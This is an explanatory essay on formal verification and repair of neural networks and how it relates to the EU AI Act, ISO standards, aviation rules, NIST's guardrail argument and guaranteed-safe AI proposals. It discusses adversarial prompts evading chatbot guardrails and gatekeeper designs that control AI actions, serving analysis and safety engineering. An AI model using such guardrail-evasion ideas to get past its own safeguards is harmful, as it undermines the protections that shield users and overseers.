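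Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a proof. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider sets in advance. *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, asks yes-or-no questions about compliance, such as whether the provider has documented error rates and completed robustness tests under difficult conditions. A provable repair could add useful evidence, but it can't replace these tests. Tao and Thakur's proof for 50 foggy photographs covers only tiny regions around those photographs, so it can't show that a classifier gets about 95% of typical photographs right, as a test on 10,000 of them can.

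Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Article 86 entitles people affected by certain high-risk decisions to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This entitlement is more explicit than anything in the binding articles of the GDPR. Article 55 requires evaluations of the most capable general-purpose models, including documented adversarial testing.

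Companies do not yet have to meet the duties for high-risk systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, these now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027, respectively.

### Repairing a system that is already on the market

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system on the market breaks the rules must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. A fast repair is valuable because the provider may otherwise have to switch the system off.

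However, the repaired system may need a new assessment, because the Act requires one after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For most uses in Annex III, the provider does the assessment itself. An independent body must assess some biometric systems and many products.

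If a repair lowers a high-risk system's accuracy by about five points, as one did with SqueezeNet, the provider has to correct the accuracy declared in the instructions, and a drawdown of that size might affect compliance. A patch that changes almost nothing outside one region would be easier to defend. The definition is also hard to apply to repairs in general. A repair that brings a system back into compliance affects its compliance, and it is unclear from the wording whether that alone makes the change substantial.

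Providers can reduce this uncertainty by planning for repairs. The first assessment could state which layers a repair may change, which requirements the provider will prove again and how much drawdown is acceptable. A repair within those limits would then be a planned change. Under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, so a bank that repairs a credit-scoring network it bought may become legally responsible for it as if it had built it.

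### A standard for proving robustness

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023) is the second part of standard 24029 and deals with formal methods. Under the standard, statistics are enough to demonstrate robustness, but proving it takes some form of formal analysis. The procedure is the same one verification researchers use, and it can end in a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

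The standard covers four properties:

- Stability is the extent to which the output stays the same when the input changes. Local robustness is a stability requirement.
- Sensitivity is the extent to which the output varies when the input changes. The two-ReLU function f is not very sensitive, since its slope never exceeds 2.
- Relevance ranks the inputs by their influence on the output. It could reveal a sign classifier that relies on a text tag in the corner of the photograph.
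- Reachability concerns whether an AI agent can get into a given set of states, such as a collision.

(A note on sensitivity contradicts the definition above it by describing a more sensitive network as less likely to change its output when the input changes in an informative way. Even a standard on formal methods can contain a mistaken specification.)

ISO/IEC also asks for a description of the inputs the network may receive. For example, a face recognition system might have to handle faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels with at least 70% of the face visible. The standard treats valid English sentences as an unbounded set because there are infinitely many, and suggests describing such inputs by attributes like maximum length. A maximum length makes the set finite, but doesn't help identify the sentences that ask for something harmful.

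The standard acknowledges problems with scale but calls formal methods applicable to all types of neural networks. This is true only if "applicable" is read loosely. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2025) notes that the networks in the main verification competition have a few hundred to a few million parameters, far fewer than new language models.

The standard is voluntary, and its stated scope is how to select, apply and manage formal methods. It has sections on design, verification, deployment and monitoring, but none on repair, so an engineer who finds a counterexample must look elsewhere for a way to remove it. Dolcetti and colleagues warn that a system is only as safe as its weakest component, and they want regulators to go further and require guarantees before companies may sell machine learning systems, as regulators do for other safety-critical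 software.

### Aviation and the White House accord

The AI Act leaves aircraft largely to aviation law, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) administers. EASA's concept paper of March 2024 covers machine learning systems that assist a person or work with one as a team. It asks developers for evidence at every stage of development, a process EASA calls learning assurance. They have to show that the training data cover the intended operating conditions, that small changes in the input do not cause large changes in the trained model's output, and that the version installed in the aircraft behaves like the version they trained. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI, which would turn much of this guidance into detailed specifications.

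Proofs can supply some of this evidence. In a joint project published in 2023, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace applied formal methods to a convolutional network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. The requirements included stability and an estimate that does not rise when the signs of wear increase. Both are region specifications of a kind that a repair method could enforce if the network violated them. Aviation also has experience with proofs, since a 2011 supplement to its main software standard lets developers replace some tests with formal analysis. A repaired network would still need approval, because every change to a certified aircraft design does.

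The main American initiative relies on auditors. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline puts into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may at first have little to audit against.

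An auditor with access to a model's secret weights could check a proof that other outsiders can't, but no useful proof exists for the large language models that most of these companies sell.

| Document | Main evidence | Formal proof | Explanation | What it requires for a faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Tests and documents | Not required | Required for users and some affected people | Correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, and sometimes assess it again |
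| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Formal analysis of robustness | Main subject | Ranking of inputs by influence | No section on repair |
| EASA guidance | Evidence from every stage of development | One accepted method | Required where people work with the system | Approval of the change |
| White House accord | Internal controls and outside audits | Not in the reported terms | Not in the reported terms | No method in the reported terms |

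### NIST's mathematical argument

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the filters and rules meant to stop a chatbot from answering forbidden requests, such as requests for instructions to make biological weapons. The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which showed that a consistent set of rules for arithmetic always leaves some true statements unprovable.

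Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, uses a later form of Gödel's theorem, due to Gregory Chaitin, that concerns the length of computer programs:

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can make one longer by adding a harmless question about the weather and an instruction to ignore it.
2. Take a forbidden prompt x and the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
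3. Suppose a reliable checker could confirm a proof of this statement for some prompt. A search program could then go through all prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepted one, and output that prompt.
4. The search program is short. Writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits, and the rest of the program stays the same whatever n is. If the rest takes 10,000 bits and n is a million, the whole program has about 10,020 bits.
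5. A program of 10,020 bits would then output a prompt that supposedly needs more than a million. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never confirm such a statement, even though infinitely many of them are true.

Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy does not follow, because the unprovable statement is about the length of programs, and a filter only has to determine whether a prompt is forbidden. A filter that blocks every prompt is a finite rule that no attacker can evade, though it is useless. A bank's chatbot that accepts only 200 approved questions is useful, and no other prompt can get past its filter.

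Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which limit the length of prompts. The number of possible prompts is finite, so in principle a table could list the right decision for each. But the table would be too large, since, as Vassilev notes, there aren't enough resources on Earth to test every prompt that fits into a modern chatbot.

NIST draws a three-part policy from the result. Red teams should constantly search for prompts that defeat the guardrails, developers should keep updating the guardrails against those prompts, and organisations should limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. This advice is sensible even if the theorem does not support it, because attackers can phrase a request in ordinary language in a practically unlimited number of ways.

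### What continuous updating means for repair

A proof that a repair has already produced still holds despite the theorem and the policy. For example, changing the output weight −1 of f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x − 1) to −1.25 guarantees that f(x) ≤ 3.5 for every x from 0 to 3, and no future attack can change that. But an attacker can look for inputs outside the specification, so a single repair isn't enough.

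Each further repair can also break the earlier ones. Suppose the owner of the repaired f later learns that f(2), which is now 2.75, has to be at least 2.8. Changing the output weight from −1.25 to −1.2 raises f(2) to 2.8, but it also raises f(3) to 3.6, which breaks the first requirement again. Changing the output weights from 1 and −1.25 to 1.05 and −1.4 meets both requirements, with f(2) at 2.8 and f(3) at 3.5.

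An owner who continuously updates a model has to keep every earlier requirement and prove all of them again after each change. Dolcetti and colleagues call verification a one-time step as long as the model does not change. For models that developers update regularly, they suggest incremental verification, which would reuse parts of earlier proofs. Each discovered fault also adds a requirement, and at some point no small repair may satisfy all of them. For a high-risk system in Europe, frequent repairs are another reason to describe the repair procedure in the first assessment.

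### Proposals for guaranteed safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, sets a much higher standard than any of these rules. Its authors include Seshia, who had called for verified AI in 2016. They want AI systems to come with quantitative safety guarantees, which need three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
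- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification within the world model.

In the example of the car that must stop before a wall, the world model gives the car's position and speed after each action, and the specification forbids touching the wall. If each braking command in the model fails with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000, and the car needs three commands to stop, a verifier can prove that the probability of a crash is at most 3 in 10,000. If the road is icy and the real brakes fail once in a hundred times, the proof is still valid for the model, but the real car's risk of crashing is much higher than the proven limit.

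The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme on this approach that Dalrymple designed. The original plan was to use powerful AI to build a "gatekeeper", a system that lets another AI act only if a proof shows that its actions meet the specification. In late 2025, after general-purpose models had improved quickly at mathematics and programming, ARIA moved the programme's emphasis from training specialised models to tools for mathematical modelling and verification. Others interested in this approach have also worked on software. *Can we secure AI with formal methods*, a newsletter from late 2025, presents VeriBench, a test in which a model has to translate a Python program into the proof language Lean, and state and prove theorems about its correctness.

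Critics most often object to the world model, because nobody can describe a city, a human body or an economy in enough detail to prove what an AI's actions will do to it. Proponents usually reply that the model can allow for a range of conditions, such as different levels of road friction, instead of being exact, and that a monitor can switch to a safe backup when observations don't match the model. This works for brakes and power grids, where engineers know roughly what can vary, but it is much less convincing for an AI that talks to millions of people.

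Other critics argue that safety proofs are impossible in principle. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) relies partly on Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. But engineers don't need such an algorithm, because they can reject any system that comes without a proof, even if some of the rejected systems are safe. The paper also cites Trakhtenbrot's theorem to argue that the problem remains on finite hardware. That theorem is about statements that must hold in all finite structures, however large, so it doesn't prevent anyone from checking one particular machine, though the check may take far too long. The paper raises a more practical difficulty with systems that modify themselves, since a proof about the current version doesn't cover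 later ones.

*The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims that no system can be both AI and safety-critical, because people use AI exactly where nobody can list all the cases in advance. The aircraft networks are a counterexample, since Katz and colleagues proved requirements that cover infinitely many of their inputs. The paper's more useful suggestion is to limit the capability of AI systems to what people can verify. Berghoff and colleagues asked for smaller models in 2020 for the same reason, but the companies that build the largest models have so far made them larger.

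### Proving what an AI produces

In October 2026 Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported progress on a different kind of proof. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had its model Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. People had written most of this software long before, and Claude wrote the proofs and corrected the bugs it found.

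The specifications came from existing "fuzz tests", which run a program on large numbers of unusual inputs to find crashes but can't prove that there are none. Claude had to prove that the program would finish normally on every input of less than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks and covered 239 places where tests feed data into the libraries.

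*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. A typical proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions had around 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction, according to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and corrected hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow a memory buffer. Researchers use the same loop of searching, correcting and proving to repair neural networks, but Claude applied it to ordinary code.

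Nobody has to read the proofs or trust Claude, because Rocq, an established proof system, has a small core program that checks every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proofs one of the best uses of language models because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. Kleppmann would also prefer AI-written code with a proof to code written by hand.

A month later, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) described a similar project at Google DeepMind in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*. Its AI agents wrote more than three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal in compiled code. The proof covers a small test program for one-to-one messages, not the whole Signal library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

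These proofs have the same kinds of limits as proofs about neural networks. Anthropic's proofs assume a simplified model of the processor and Linux, and they show only that the programs do not crash, so a library could still compute wrong results. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved. The parts outside the proof can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how fuzzing a verified compression program revealed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime system, on which the program depends. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), from a company that sells verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, writing the right specification is increasingly the hard part.

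Anthropic could avoid much of that difficulty because "does not crash" has a precise meaning for almost any program. The same technique could prove that the code that runs a neural network never crashes, but that proof wouldn't cover the network's answers. A program that calculates f could be proven never to crash and still output 4 for x = 3. The technique does offer a way to use an unverified AI. If the AI has to deliver a program with a proof, a hidden fault in its weights can't make a false proof pass a sound checker. This protects people only from faults that the specification covers, and it doesn't help when the AI's output is advice, a diagnosis or a real-world action.

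### Where the requirements are precise enough

Aviation is the sector best suited to formal repair. Its requirements refer to measurable quantities such as distances and speeds, its networks can be small, and its regulator already accepts formal analysis as evidence. Other machines with few sensors are the next best suited.

| Use | A requirement that a solver can check | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
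| Aircraft collision avoidance | Advice for a given range of distances, angles and speeds | Certainty that the requirement itself is right |
| Predicting wear | The estimated life must not rise as the signs of wear increase | An agreed range of sensor readings |
| Controlling a machine | The machine never reaches an unsafe state | An accurate model of the machine |
| Drug dosing | The insulin dose must not rise as blood sugar falls | A reliable model of different patients |
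| Lending | The same decision whatever the applicant's gender | A formula for indirect discrimination |
| Recognising pedestrians | Small changes to the pixels leave the label unchanged | A definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels |
| Chatbots | None for harmful or dishonest text | The range of inputs and the set of allowed outputs |

A filter is usually enough to enforce a fixed limit, such as a maximum dose. Repair is more useful when the right output depends on the input, as in the first two rows of the table.

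Only part of a lender's legal duty is precisely defined, because a court may also ask whether the lender's use of addresses or job histories disadvantages one group without good reason.

A precise requirement is also of little use if a sector's rules exclude neural networks. Makers of industrial safety systems can often state exactly what their equipment must do, such as close a valve whenever the pressure passes a set limit, but IEC 61508 largely keeps AI out of such equipment.
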